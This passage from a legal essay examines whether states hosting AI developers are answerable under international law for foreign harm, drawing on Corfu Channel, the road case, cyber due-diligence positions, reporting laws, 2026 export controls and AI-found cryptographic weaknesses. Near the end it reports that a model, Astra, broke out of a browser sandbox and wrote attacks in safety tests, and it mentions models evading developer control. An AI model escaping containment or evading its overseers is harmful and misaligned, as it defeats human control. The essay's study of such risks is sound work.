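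The judges were deciding whether Nicaragua was behind the arms supply, as part of an argument about self-defence, so their remarks on diligence are not a ruling on what Nicaragua ought to have known. The comparison is still useful, and for AI it mostly works against the host state, because the host is the best-equipped state, whereas in Central America that was an outsider complaining about a weaker state. If a foreign agency with fewer staff and less access found that an American model could do something dangerous, the United States could hardly argue that it could not have been expected to find the same thing. If foreign agencies, academics and the developer had all tested the model and found nothing, the United States would have a good defence under the 1986 judgment. A foreign government that suspects a danger also has a reason to share the details, since the host state can use its silence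 as Nicaragua did.

### The duty to find out whether there is a risk

The Court went further in a dispute about a road that Costa Rica had begun building on its own territory. The route was nearly 160 kilometres long, and 108 kilometres of it ran along the San Juan River, which is Nicaraguan water, in places within five metres of the bank. Nicaragua complained that nobody had assessed the environmental effects beforehand. Costa Rica replied that it had made a preliminary assessment when it decided to build and had concluded that the road posed no risk of significant harm.

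The International Court of Justice's *Certain Activities and Construction of a Road* (2015) sets out what Costa Rica should have done. Before a state starts an activity that could harm another state's environment, it must objectively evaluate the relevant circumstances to determine whether there is a risk of significant harm. If there is, it must carry out an environmental impact assessment before work begins. If the assessment confirms the risk, it must notify the other state and consult it where necessary to decide on precautions. Costa Rica could have determined the risk through a preliminary assessment, but it produced no evidence that it had made one. Its later studies examined damage from stretches of road that already existed. The Court held that Costa Rica had broken its obligation to carry out an environmental impact assessment.

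Failing to look is a breach in its own right, which narrows the defence of ignorance. A claimant who relies on constructive knowledge has to show that a reasonable search would have revealed the danger. Suppose a government tests nothing, and a model then helps someone to attack a foreign hospital network. The government might answer the charge that it ought to have known by proving that the tests available at the time would have missed the model's ability, but that would not answer the charge that it never checked. Nicaragua won its claim that Costa Rica had failed to assess the environmental impact of its road, even though it did not show that the road had caused it significant harm. Because it had not shown such harm, it received a declaration that Costa Rica had broken the law but no compensation.

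The judges also used facts available at the end of 2010 to decide for themselves whether the road had been risky. They looked at its length, its closeness to the river, the slopes and former forest it crossed, the chance of hurricanes and earthquakes, and the protected wetlands nearby. A government could have learned most of this from a map. The threshold at which a state must investigate is therefore low, and a state cannot raise it by describing its project as modest.

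Costa Rica also argued that an emergency, Nicaragua's occupation of nearby land, had left no time for an assessment. A host state might well try to adapt this argument. The Court left open whether an emergency could ever be an excuse, but found that Costa Rica had not shown one. The road was going to take years to build, there was no imminent threat of fighting in the areas it crossed, and the decree proclaiming the emergency came after work had begun. A government that skipped tests for fear of losing a technological race to a rival power would have to explain why several weeks of testing could not fit into a development programme lasting years.

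The Court derived the duty to assess risk from due diligence, which covers private activity as well as the state's own. A host state could argue that it pursues nothing when a private company trains a model, since the Court wrote that the obligation "rests on the State pursuing the activity", and Costa Rica was building the road itself. But the Court wrote that sentence to settle which of the two neighbours had to assess the road. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles also support applying the duty to private activity. Under them, a state must require its prior authorisation for risky activities by anyone on its territory, which according to the commentary implies that the state must find out whether such activities are taking place. Authorisation would be a large step for AI, but a state can find out what companies are doing without requiring a licence.

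Judges and scholars disagree about where this duty comes from. Brunnée, in *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, contrasts two separate opinions in the road case. Judge Donoghue thought a careless state could be responsible at the planning stage even if no damage followed, and she doubted that the assessment was an independent obligation. Judge Dugard thought it was, and worried that otherwise a state whose project turned out harmless could argue in hindsight that it had never owed any diligence. The majority treated the duties as separate and found no breach of the no-harm duty itself without significant harm. Before any AI disaster, then, a claimant's safest complaint would be that the host state had not assessed the risk. Brunnée adds that the preventive duties require states "to know what needs to be notified", which goes further than requiring them to pass on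 what they already know.

In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state falls short of due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". Brunnée noticed that the judges in the road case did not adopt this standard, and she doubted how widely it would be accepted. But in its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice quoted the phrase with approval. It also held that due diligence requires states "to actively pursue the scientific information necessary" to judge how likely and how serious a harm is, so waiting for scientists to come forward is not enough. The opinion is advisory and concerns the environment.

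Under the same passage, a state that lacks the capacity to get and use scientific information, perhaps because it has too little money, may not be in breach if it fails to take precautions. More capable states must do more, and the Court added that limited means cannot justify "undue delay or a general exemption".

### What governments have accepted for cyber operations

None of these cases involved software. The closest digital parallel is the debate over hacking, where governments have had to decide what they ought to know about attacks that private people launch from their networks. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for unlawful digital operations. The experts called this norm voluntary and worded it with "should", so it does not bind states by itself.

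The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement of the law that independent experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, takes a firmer view. The experts agreed unanimously that the Corfu Channel duty applies to cyber operations as binding law. They accepted constructive knowledge as sufficient but rejected a duty to take general preventive measures. Government positions differ a good deal, as the same centre's online collection, CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, shows.

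| Position on cyber operations | Who took it, and when |
|---|---|
| A binding duty exists, and it is enough that the state should have known | Netherlands (2019), Norway, Romania and Switzerland (2021), Sweden (2022), Costa Rica and Ireland (2023), Austria, Czech Republic and the African Union (2024) |
| A state that is aware of a wrongful act should take reasonable steps; no mention of what it should have known | Australia (2020) |
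| Whether a binding duty exists is still under study | Canada (2022) |
| Not convinced that a binding duty exists; if it does, only actual knowledge should count | New Zealand (2020) |
| No binding customary rule established | Israel (2020), United Kingdom and United States (2021) |

Norway gave the most concrete explanation of its standard, saying that a state should have known of an operation if it would have become aware of it "in the normal course of events". That is more likely where the attackers used well-known, easily detected malware than something sophisticated and new. Austria added that a state needs a minimum of government infrastructure and capacity to exercise diligence. In its example, a victim state traces an attack to a hacker group abroad and notifies the government there, which rejects the allegation and refuses to investigate. Austria regards that refusal as a breach.

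These statements fall well short of a settled rule. Ireland accepts constructive knowledge only where it "can be ascertained to an appropriate level", and concedes in the same position paper that states seem to lack a shared understanding of when constructive knowledge is enough and by what standard to judge it. Singapore asked in 2021 for more discussion of how much knowledge the duty requires. Most of the states that host or could host major AI developers are missing from the top row of the table. China's 2021 statement uses the word "knowingly" without explaining it.

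Nearly all the positions also concern an attack that is under way or about to start. When the Netherlands refers to what a state should be aware of, it means a particular cyber operation that violates another state's rights. That is much closer to Albania's minefield than to the risk that a new kind of model creates. Ireland comes closest to covering that kind of risk, because it would require a state to take preventive measures once it knows of an identifiable risk that actors within its jurisdiction *intend* to do harm. Even this would not cover a developer that intends no harm.

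The cyber positions help a claimant more than the environmental cases do on whether the duty of prevention covers software. The 2001 articles cover only harm through physical consequences, so it was doubtful that they applied to software. Costa Rica's statement extends the duty to non-physical harms that digital technology causes. Norway's applies due diligence wherever hazardous activities risk harm across borders, "regardless of the nature of the activity". Two governments' statements do not establish custom, but a claimant can cite them to answer the objection about software.

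New Zealand denies any obligation to monitor all cyber activity. Austria, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Ireland and Norway accept the duty of diligence but also reject a duty of general monitoring. Austria also warned that states must not use diligence as an excuse to infringe human rights, which is a real danger if governments read everyone's traffic in the name of protecting their neighbours.

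### Does international law contain a general duty of due diligence?

The United States has questioned whether a general obligation of due diligence exists, not only how much knowledge it would require. In 2021 it stated that it had not identified the state practice and *opinio juris*, the belief that a practice is legally required, to support such an obligation. Neil McDonald took a similar position in *The Role of Due Diligence in International Law* (2019), arguing that international law contains no general principle of due diligence and that the phrase only describes how much effort a particular rule requires.

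Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias replied in *Cyber Due Diligence* (2021) that lawyers were stuck in an all-or-nothing debate. They argue that older duties to protect other states and individuals already apply to cyberspace by default, whether or not states have agreed on a special principle for it. These include the Corfu Channel duty, the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, and obligations under human-rights law. On Samantha Besson's account, each area of law adapts the standard of diligence to its own subject, so diligence can likewise matter without a single uniform rule.

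McDonald is persuasive that due diligence is only a standard, but a claimant in an AI case can accept this and rely on the no-harm rule, which is a duty in its own right. The dispute is then whether that duty extends beyond the environment. The American objection is stronger here, because the Court's clearest rulings on finding out about risks are all environmental. Coco and Dias need general rules to apply to new technology without fresh agreement, which is how customary law normally works. Nobody negotiated a special rule for mines off Saranda, for example. The United States and Britain are also awkwardly placed to object, because the United States won the Trail Smelter award on the duty not to let one's territory injure a neighbour, and Britain won Corfu Channel.

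Even the American statement says that a state notified of harmful activity coming from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address such activity". It is unclear whether the United States meant this as law, but an injured state that sends Washington a detailed notice of an attack by an AI system would be asking only for what the United States has endorsed.

### What a reasonable host state would find out about AI

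If the no-harm rule does apply to AI, how hard a state must look for a risk depends on the state's capacity and on the harm in question. In its climate opinion, the Court held that a more probable and more serious harm calls for more demanding conduct, and that a rich state with developed institutions must do more than a poor one. Both considerations raise the standard for the United States on catastrophic AI risk.

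A reasonable government would begin with simple steps. It would know which few American companies train frontier models, roughly when their next models are due and what they expect those models to do. It would read their system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests, risks and safeguards. These are public, and on Norway's reasoning a state can hardly claim to have missed what anyone could easily find. It would then ask the companies about unpublished results and disagreements among their own safety staff. None of this needs a large agency, and a few competent officials could do much of it by phone.

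Testing costs more, but a government has reasons to do some of it itself. A company cannot easily check a model's advice on nuclear weapons without secret data, and it has a commercial interest in favourable results. Testing also has to be repeated. The Court held in the road case that a state must, where necessary, monitor a project's effects throughout its life. Models can become more capable after release, as users connect them to new tools or find better ways of prompting them, so an old test may understate what a model can do now.

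A reasonable host state would not find everything. It would not discover an ability that no test of the time could bring out, because no properly informed observer could have known of it. It would not know what every user types, and should not try to. It might also miss a small, unknown developer that trained a dangerous system cheaply.

Israel's 2020 statement explains why the large developers are different. Israel accepted that due diligence is useful in environmental law, where the state typically controls or at least oversees the harmful activity, as when it regulates a polluting power plant. It argued that the rule does not transfer to cyberspace, which is mostly private and decentralised. Training a frontier model is also private, but it is centralised, like a power plant. It takes very large data centres, enormous amounts of electricity and a well-known company. Inspecting five or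 ten such companies is ordinary regulation, so the case against monitoring millions of networks does not apply.

Concentration answers the objection only for development, though. Once a company offers a model to hundreds of millions of people, misuse looks much more like the hacking that Israel had in mind. If a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and neither the company nor the government can see how it is used. A host state could then plead ignorance of a particular attack much more easily than ignorance of the model's ability to carry one out. The period before release is therefore the most important one legally, because the state can still learn a good deal by asking a few people.

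A government might answer that its laws gave it no power to ask. Britain made a similar argument in the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, after it had failed to stop its shipyards from supplying warships to the Confederacy. The tribunal replied that a neutral state is obliged to amend its laws when they are insufficient. The case concerned neutrality in war, but the reasoning applies here too, because a state whose legislature could require answers and chooses not to can't say that its laws prevented it from knowing.

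### When a government stops looking

The two main Western host states, Britain and the United States, have both created bodies to examine AI risk. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and directed it towards serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to evaluate AI capabilities that may threaten national security, giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. A government that tells officials to test whether AI can help people make weapons has recognised at least a plausible indication of risk, and under the Court's climate opinion a state may not disregard such an indication.

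Suppose one of these governments then halved its testing staff, or closed the testing body, and a model that nobody had examined helped cause a disaster abroad. The government's best argument would be that international law does not tell it how to organise its civil service. In Pulp Mills the Court left the content of an assessment to each state, and in the climate opinion it excused states that lack the necessary resources. A state that had cut its testing staff might say it now lacks those resources.

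That argument is mistaken because the duty depends on the resources of the state, not those of one agency. The Court requires a state to use "all the means at its disposal", and a rich country that closes a laboratory can still pay for one. The Tehran judgment also counts against the argument. Iran's successful rescue in February showed what it could have done in November, and a year of competent testing would likewise show what a government was able to find out before it stopped testing.

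A state's motive for not knowing would matter as well. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the United States Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court treated this as equivalent to knowledge. The company in that case had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. International courts have not adopted the wilful blindness test for states, and proving what a whole government believed would be difficult. The test would fit a government that cut its testers because it disliked what they were finding. A government that cut them only to save money would not be wilfully blind, though it could still be treated as knowing what a reasonable state would have learned.

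The constructive standard removes most of the incentive a government might otherwise have never to start testing, since a state with no testing body is also judged by what a reasonable state would have discovered. Cutting a testing programme is not always a breach either. A government could close its own laboratory and require developers to pay for independent tests, or rely on an ally's agency and read its reports carefully. But it could not give up every way of finding out about the risks and then offer its ignorance as a defence.

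## When a developer's knowledge becomes the state's knowledge

The company that trained a frontier model employs the people best placed to know what it can do. They run the tests, often see a worrying result months before any outsider could, and know which results the company did not disclose. If the law treated everything they know as known to the host state, a claimant would have very little left to prove.

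International law does not automatically treat a developer's knowledge as the state's. A company is a separate person from the state, and in Corfu Channel the Court refused to presume that a government knows what happens on its territory merely because it controls that territory. It would therefore be odd to presume that a government knows what is in every company's files. A claimant has to show that the information reached the state, or would have reached it if the state had made reasonable enquiries.

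### Whose knowledge counts

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are separate from its articles on prevention, are the closest thing to a rulebook for attributing conduct to a state. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, treats them as the authoritative codification. Under article 4, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as ministries, courts, police forces and intelligence agencies. Article 5 adds bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise public authority, such as a private firm that runs a prison. Article 8 adds people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

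All three articles concern conduct, and none mentions knowledge. The Commission accepts in its commentary that a breach may depend on the "knowledge of relevant State organs or agents", but does not specify which organs are relevant.

It makes sense to apply the rules for attributing conduct to knowledge as well, since a state can know things only through the people who act for it. But if a soldier shoots someone across a border, the state has done it, even if no general ever hears, whereas knowledge matters under the no-harm rule because it bears on whether the state had a chance to prevent harm. A state has no real chance if the only official who knows of a danger is a museum guard whose brother works at an AI company.

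The International Court of Justice has not set out a test for when an official's knowledge counts as the state's, but its cases point towards one. In Corfu Channel, it inferred what the Albanian government knew directly from what its coastguards must have seen. In 2007, it held that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, relying on the information the authorities in Belgrade had and on what President Milošević understood. Both decisions fit a rule that an official's knowledge counts if the official's job includes acting on it or passing it to someone who can. A defending state could argue for a narrower rule, such as one that counts only ministers' knowledge, but Albania's coastguards were not ministers, and such a rule would protect any government whose civil servants did not pass on bad news.

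Article 5 would cover an outside laboratory only if the law gave it some public power, such as the power to inspect developers or block a release. An evaluator that a company hires for its own purposes has no such power, so the state learns what the evaluator finds only when somebody tells it.

Article 8 is of limited help to a claimant. In the Nicaragua case, the Court declined to hold the United States responsible for abuses by the contra rebels. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, but the evidence did not show that it had effective control of the operations concerned. A developer that the government tests, licenses or asks to slow down is much further from being its agent than the contras were. The company might still act for the state on a narrow matter, for example if the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and electronic spying agency,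 instructed it to run a particular test. The result would then arguably be the state's knowledge as soon as the company's engineer read it.

Governments also learn about AI risks as customers. Boutin argues that a state can incur responsibility for military AI during development or procurement, before deployment. Procurement officers are state organs, so when a developer gives them its test results, the state has those results. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A claimant would want to know what the companies told the department about their models' dangers.

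Coco and Dias (2024) point out in *Handle with Care* that the Corfu Channel duty also covers harm caused by private people, so a claimant need not attribute the company's *acts* to the state as well.

### Does California's knowledge belong to the United States?

Some of the most detailed American reporting rules are state laws, so the reports go to officials in California or New York. Article 4 treats the organs of a central government and those of a territorial unit alike. The International Court of Justice applied the same principle in 1999, when it ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German national, while his case was pending. The Court observed that the governor of Arizona had to act in line with the country's international undertakings. Arizona executed him anyway, and the Court later found that the United States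 had breached its order. The conduct of a Californian agency is therefore attributable to the United States.

It is less certain that the federal government knows what the state agency knows. The better view is that a report counts as known to the United States once the agency has had a reasonable time to pass it on. The federal government would object that a state emergency office has no authority over foreign relations and cannot stop a developer from training a model. But if that settled the matter, a federal country could avoid being treated as knowing about a risk by leaving all the reporting to its regions. What counts as a reasonable time depends on the report. The agency should telephone the same day about an attack in progress, while a routine quarterly summary could wait some weeks.

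Constructive knowledge gives much the same result. California's law expressly lets the emergency office send incident reports to the federal government, and a careful federal government would ask for them. The argument over attribution therefore matters in practice only for a short period after a report arrives.

### What developers have to report

The table lists the main channels. Under the EU's AI Act, a model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities are especially powerful, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

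| Channel | What the authority receives | Recipient | Timing | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold; reports of serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office (some incidents also go to national authorities) | Notice within two weeks; incidents "without undue delay" | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice, for developers that sign it | Safety framework; report on each model's risks; serious incidents | AI Office | Framework within five working days; model report normally by launch; first incident report within 2 to 15 days, by type | Published July 2025 |
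| California's SB 53 | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from the developer's own internal use; critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets; incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours of determining that one occurred | 1 January 2027 |
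| Voluntary federal testing agreements | Access to major new models | NIST, the federal standards agency | Before and after public release | August 2024 |
| US securities filings | Risks that matter to investors; material cybersecurity incidents | Securities and Exchange Commission | With a share offering and in periodic reports; cyber incidents within four business days of the company judging them material | Long-standing; cyber rule since December 2023 |

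The European reports are the fullest, but they go to the European Union's AI Office, which has no obligation to forward an American developer's report to Washington. A claimant against the United States therefore could not rely on the filing alone to show that the government knew. The European Union is also not a state, so even a claimant against France, which hosts the developer Mistral, would have to show that a French authority received the information or should have asked for it.

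The reports can still help a claimant prove what the United States *ought* to have known. A San Francisco developer that can report a model's risks to the EU could also report them to the US government. If the United States never asked for such a report, it would struggle to argue that it could not have obtained the information.

The European system has gaps too. Its duties apply to models on the EU market, so a company could keep a dangerous model for its own use in the United States without having to report anything to the AI Office under them. Only companies that sign the code must file its more detailed reports, and Meta refused to sign in July 2025. The code also allows redactions required by a signatory's national security laws, so the host state could keep the most sensitive findings out of those reports.

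California's law covers the right territory and comes closest to addressing catastrophe. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The model must be involved in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyber-attack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The victims can be in any country. A quarterly summary reporting such a risk would give a claimant nearly everything the 2001 articles on prevention require, because it would identify an activity, how it could cause harm and the rough scale of that harm.

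The law leaves considerable gaps. The Office of Emergency Services gets only summaries of the developer's assessments, and these cover only the developer's internal use of its models. For use by customers, the developer publishes its assessments, and the state learns what the public learns. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas the European code asks signatories to report a serious security breach, including theft of the weights, within five days. On paper, the EU could hear about the theft of an American model before California was entitled to. The law does protect safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, which gives officials another way to learn what the company would rather keep to itself.

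New York's act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it is not evidence of what anyone knew in 2026. It will then shorten the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to three. Some developers have still reported incidents late, however, and a deadline that starts when a company *determines* that an incident happened gives the company some control over when it must report.

Securities filings are the weakest channel. Companies write them to tell investors what could lower the value of their shares, and to protect themselves from lawsuits if that value falls. A developer might warn that its products could cause serious harm and expose it to liability. That warning is too general to identify a danger, and the officials who receive it work on financial disclosure. A filing is more useful when it is specific. If a company told investors that a particular model had a particular dangerous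 ability, the government could hardly argue later that nobody had thought so at the time.

### Federal testing and the June export controls

The federal agreements differ from all of these because they give the government access to the model itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, NIST's deals with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the agency access to major new models before and after their release. Officials who test a model do not have to rely on its developer's account, and the state has actual knowledge of their findings from the day they make them.

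In 2026 much of this work stopped being public. On 2 June, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409*, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Federal Register, 2026). The Congressional Research Service describes the order's focus as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and sees it as part of a shift away from AI safety in the sense of models that act on human values. According to an analysis in the national security law journal Lawfare, the director of the NSA designates "covered frontier models" through a classified process. The analysis also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report, published a week after the signing, that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's civilian testing body, to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect, though testing continued.

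This is awkward for a claimant, because the government was learning more while outsiders could see less. The framework that followed from the order was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as uncertain whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The legal publication Just Security noted that it was unclear what happens to the government's access after the order's 30-day period. A company and the government might keep a model within a circle of "trusted partners" indefinitely. Other states would then have no way to test the model, and the host state would know of a hazard that it had helped to hide.

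The government's actions provide some of the evidence of its knowledge that is missing from its files. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had unusual hacking abilities. In June, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Export controls limit what foreigners may obtain, but these ended all public access to the models, presumably because a public service cannot easily separate foreign users from American ones. The think tank thought that the step was unprecedented and that a supposedly voluntary framework had in effect become a licensing system.

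A government does not normally force a leading national company to withdraw a new product without reason. The natural inference is that officials believed foreign users could do serious damage with these models, and therefore knew of a risk arising from a given activity. The episode also establishes the other condition for due diligence, power over the source of the risk, because the company withdrew the models when the government ordered it to.

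The inference has limits because export controls also serve trade and rivalry with China, so the government could say that it wanted to keep a technological lead and did not particularly fear harm. Even if it did fear harm, it may have been worried about attacks on American networks rather than foreign ones. That would not help it much, because a model that can break into a power company in Ohio can break into one in Portugal, and the rule depends on what a state knew, not on why it was worried. The stronger defence is that the controls were a reasonable effort, which is all the rule requires.

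The restriction did not keep this family of models from the public for long. On 9 November Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 for general use, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. It kept Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model without those limits, for approved organisations. The government may have been satisfied that the safeguards reduced the danger. But a claimant could still use the June order to show that the government knew of the risk by then, and the dispute would be about whether the safeguards were good enough.

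### The cryptography disclosures

The clearest case of company knowledge becoming state knowledge emerged in December 2026. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords private. The companies wrote that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and "exact discovery timelines". They added that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

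The government had already confirmed the core of this. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported a joint statement of 2 December in which the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office acknowledged that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice gave special weight to official statements in which a state acknowledges facts unfavourable to itself, and treated press reports mainly as support for other evidence. On that approach, a claimant could use the joint statement to prove that the United States knew of these discoveries by 2 December.

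The government probably knew much earlier, but the evidence for this is weaker. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the private talks back to the summer and reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their progress on the mathematics behind encryption was much faster than expected. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause this work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) adds that the agency was considering tighter restrictions. VandeHei's account is one journalist's reporting on confidential conversations, and a report of rapid progress would have told the government less than a report of a specific weakness. The companies have refused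 to publish their timelines, so it is uncertain exactly when the state knew.

Other states knew less, and most of them learned it later. Any government could have read Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, which described improved attacks on two algorithms, one of them in a deliberately weakened form. The results affected no system in use, but they showed that a model could make advances of this kind. A foreign ministry with one competent cryptographer could have drawn that conclusion.

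Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, telling journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He did not identify the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. The same day, the prime minister's office said it agreed with the American assessment that the risk was serious but not imminent, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026). In its notice, the NCSC told organisations to act urgently on its existing timetable for moving to the new standards.

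States outside that circle seem to have had only the public warning of 2 December, which did not identify the algorithms. Even specialists struggled to interpret it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a confused week in which Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards on Monday and the NSA urged a faster move to those same standards on Wednesday. Whitehouse had to explain that the two discoveries were unrelated. The agency that had received the companies' reports also breaks codes, which gives other governments a reason to wonder whether they were told everything.

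This episode could help a claimant considerably. The government knew that frontier models were being tested and used on cryptographic problems, knew of a way this might hurt people abroad, and was concerned enough to ask for a pause. The official position that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" is not a complete answer, because the 2001 articles do not require the danger to be immediate. But it is relevant to the size of the risk, and Whitehouse expected any exploitation to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of ordinary criminals. The episode also does not prove that Washington knew of catastrophic AI risk in general, since a government can know that a model finds flaws in encryption without knowing whether it can help make a pathogen.

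None of the compulsory channels clearly required these reports. The companies had found weaknesses in tests, but nobody had died, lost a model or suffered an attack, so there was no incident to report to California or Brussels. A quarterly summary to California might have mentioned the matter if a developer had judged it a catastrophic risk. The most important disclosure of the year was therefore voluntary, and a less scrupulous developer could have kept quiet without obviously breaking any of these laws.

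### Filings that nobody reads

A government's lawyers would object that receiving a document is different from knowing what is in it. Agencies receive far more documents than their staff can read. If a warning sits unopened in an inbox in Sacramento, no government employee knows about the danger, so it seems false to say that the United States does.

The objection is right about actual knowledge, and it would succeed if New Zealand's view prevailed that only actual knowledge counts. A claimant could try to infer from the registered delivery of a report that somebody read it, as the Court inferred that Albania's lookouts saw the minelayers. But a log showing that nobody opened the file would defeat the inference.

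Under the constructive standard, the answer depends on why the state has the document. California asks developers for incident reports so that its emergency office can learn of dangers, and reading those reports is surely part of what Norway called the normal course of events. An agency that leaves them unread has failed in its purpose, and a deliberate decision not to read them would be worse because it comes close to wilful blindness. The Securities and Exchange Commission, by contrast, receives filings to protect investors, and no reasonable government would expect the Commission's accountants to recognise a biological hazard on page 140 of an annual report. A claimant who points to a sentence there should have little success unless an official responsible for AI had some reason to look.

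A developer could bury one alarming test in thousands of pages of routine results, and a small agency might miss it despite working diligently. It would be unfair to treat the state as knowing about the test from the day of delivery. It is fairer to ask when a competent office with adequate staff would have found it, and whether the state provided that staff.

### Would this discourage disclosure laws?

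The other objection is that a state gathers evidence against itself when it requires developers to report, while a state that doesn't require reports has less evidence on file. If international law counted the reports against the first state, legislators might prefer not to pass reporting laws, which would make everyone less safe.

A reporting law can expose a state to liability by giving it knowledge of a risk, but this danger is smaller than it looks, largely because a state that knows of a risk is in breach only if it then fails to make reasonable efforts. The reporting law is itself one of those efforts. Suppose two states each host a developer whose model helps to cripple a foreign port. The first state had received a report and ordered the company to add safeguards, which failed. The second had never asked for a report. The first can show a court a record of diligence, whereas the second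 must explain why it made no enquiries. The first would be worse off only if it had read the report and done nothing, and in that case there is little reason to protect it.

Confidentiality further weakens a legislature's incentive to avoid requiring reports. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and the AI Office has to protect the business secrets it receives. A foreign claimant would struggle to obtain the documents, so a legislature has little to fear from their existence, but the same secrecy deprives injured states of the proof they need.

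A better version of the objection concerns the companies. In 2026 developers told the government about their cryptographic work, though no law clearly required them to, and the government asked them to stop it. Another developer might see this and finish its research before reporting it. If host states fear being held responsible for risks they know about, they may respond to each voluntary report with heavier restrictions, and companies may stop reporting. Compulsory disclosure reduces this problem because a company would have to break the law to avoid restrictions by staying silent. This is a reason to widen reporting duties to cover dangerous findings as well as incidents, not to ignore the reports governments already have.

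## What published findings of dangerous capabilities prove

Some evidence of what a host state knows about AI risk is already public. Developers publish test results in their system cards, and the British and American governments also test models. Most of the results come from dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as help make a weapon or attack computer systems. A claimant would use them much as the Court used the night test at Saranda, to show what the state must have seen. Judge Krylov objected that the conditions of that test differed from those of the real night, and the same objection applies to AI evaluations.

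### How an evaluation works

Testers start with a threat narrow enough to measure. For example, they can test whether a model could help someone with a basic science degree make a pathogen, whereas whether it "could cause a catastrophe" is too broad to test. They then need a safe substitute for the harm. For hacking, the model can attack computers set up for the purpose. In a capture-the-flag task it must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string, and in a cyber range it must get through a whole simulated network, one machine after another. For biology, testers use exam questions, or a trial in which one group has the model, another has only the internet, and experts compare their work.

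A score means little until the testers compare it with a threshold, ideally one fixed in advance. OpenAI first published its framework of thresholds in December 2023. One way for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity is to write working attacks on many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention", using zero-days (flaws that the software's makers do not know about). OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only "High".

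The result should then lead to a decision. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, in August 2026 because it had reached critical hacking ability in safety tests. SecurityWeek reports that Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra also found two previously unknown flaws on its own and broke out of a browser's protective sandbox to run commands on the computer. OpenAI's rules required extra safeguards before release. By the company's measure, Astra now refuses 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

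A published threshold helps a claimant because the company decided what counted as dangerous before it had a particular product to sell. Once the company announces that a model has crossed the threshold, the host state can hardly argue that a properly informed observer would have seen no cause for concern. But the company wrote the threshold, can rewrite it, and judges whether its own models have crossed it. The threshold is also not a legal test, since a model rated below "Critical" may still carry a risk of significant harm, which is all that the 2001 articles on prevention require.

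### Biology: a risk that developers could not rule out

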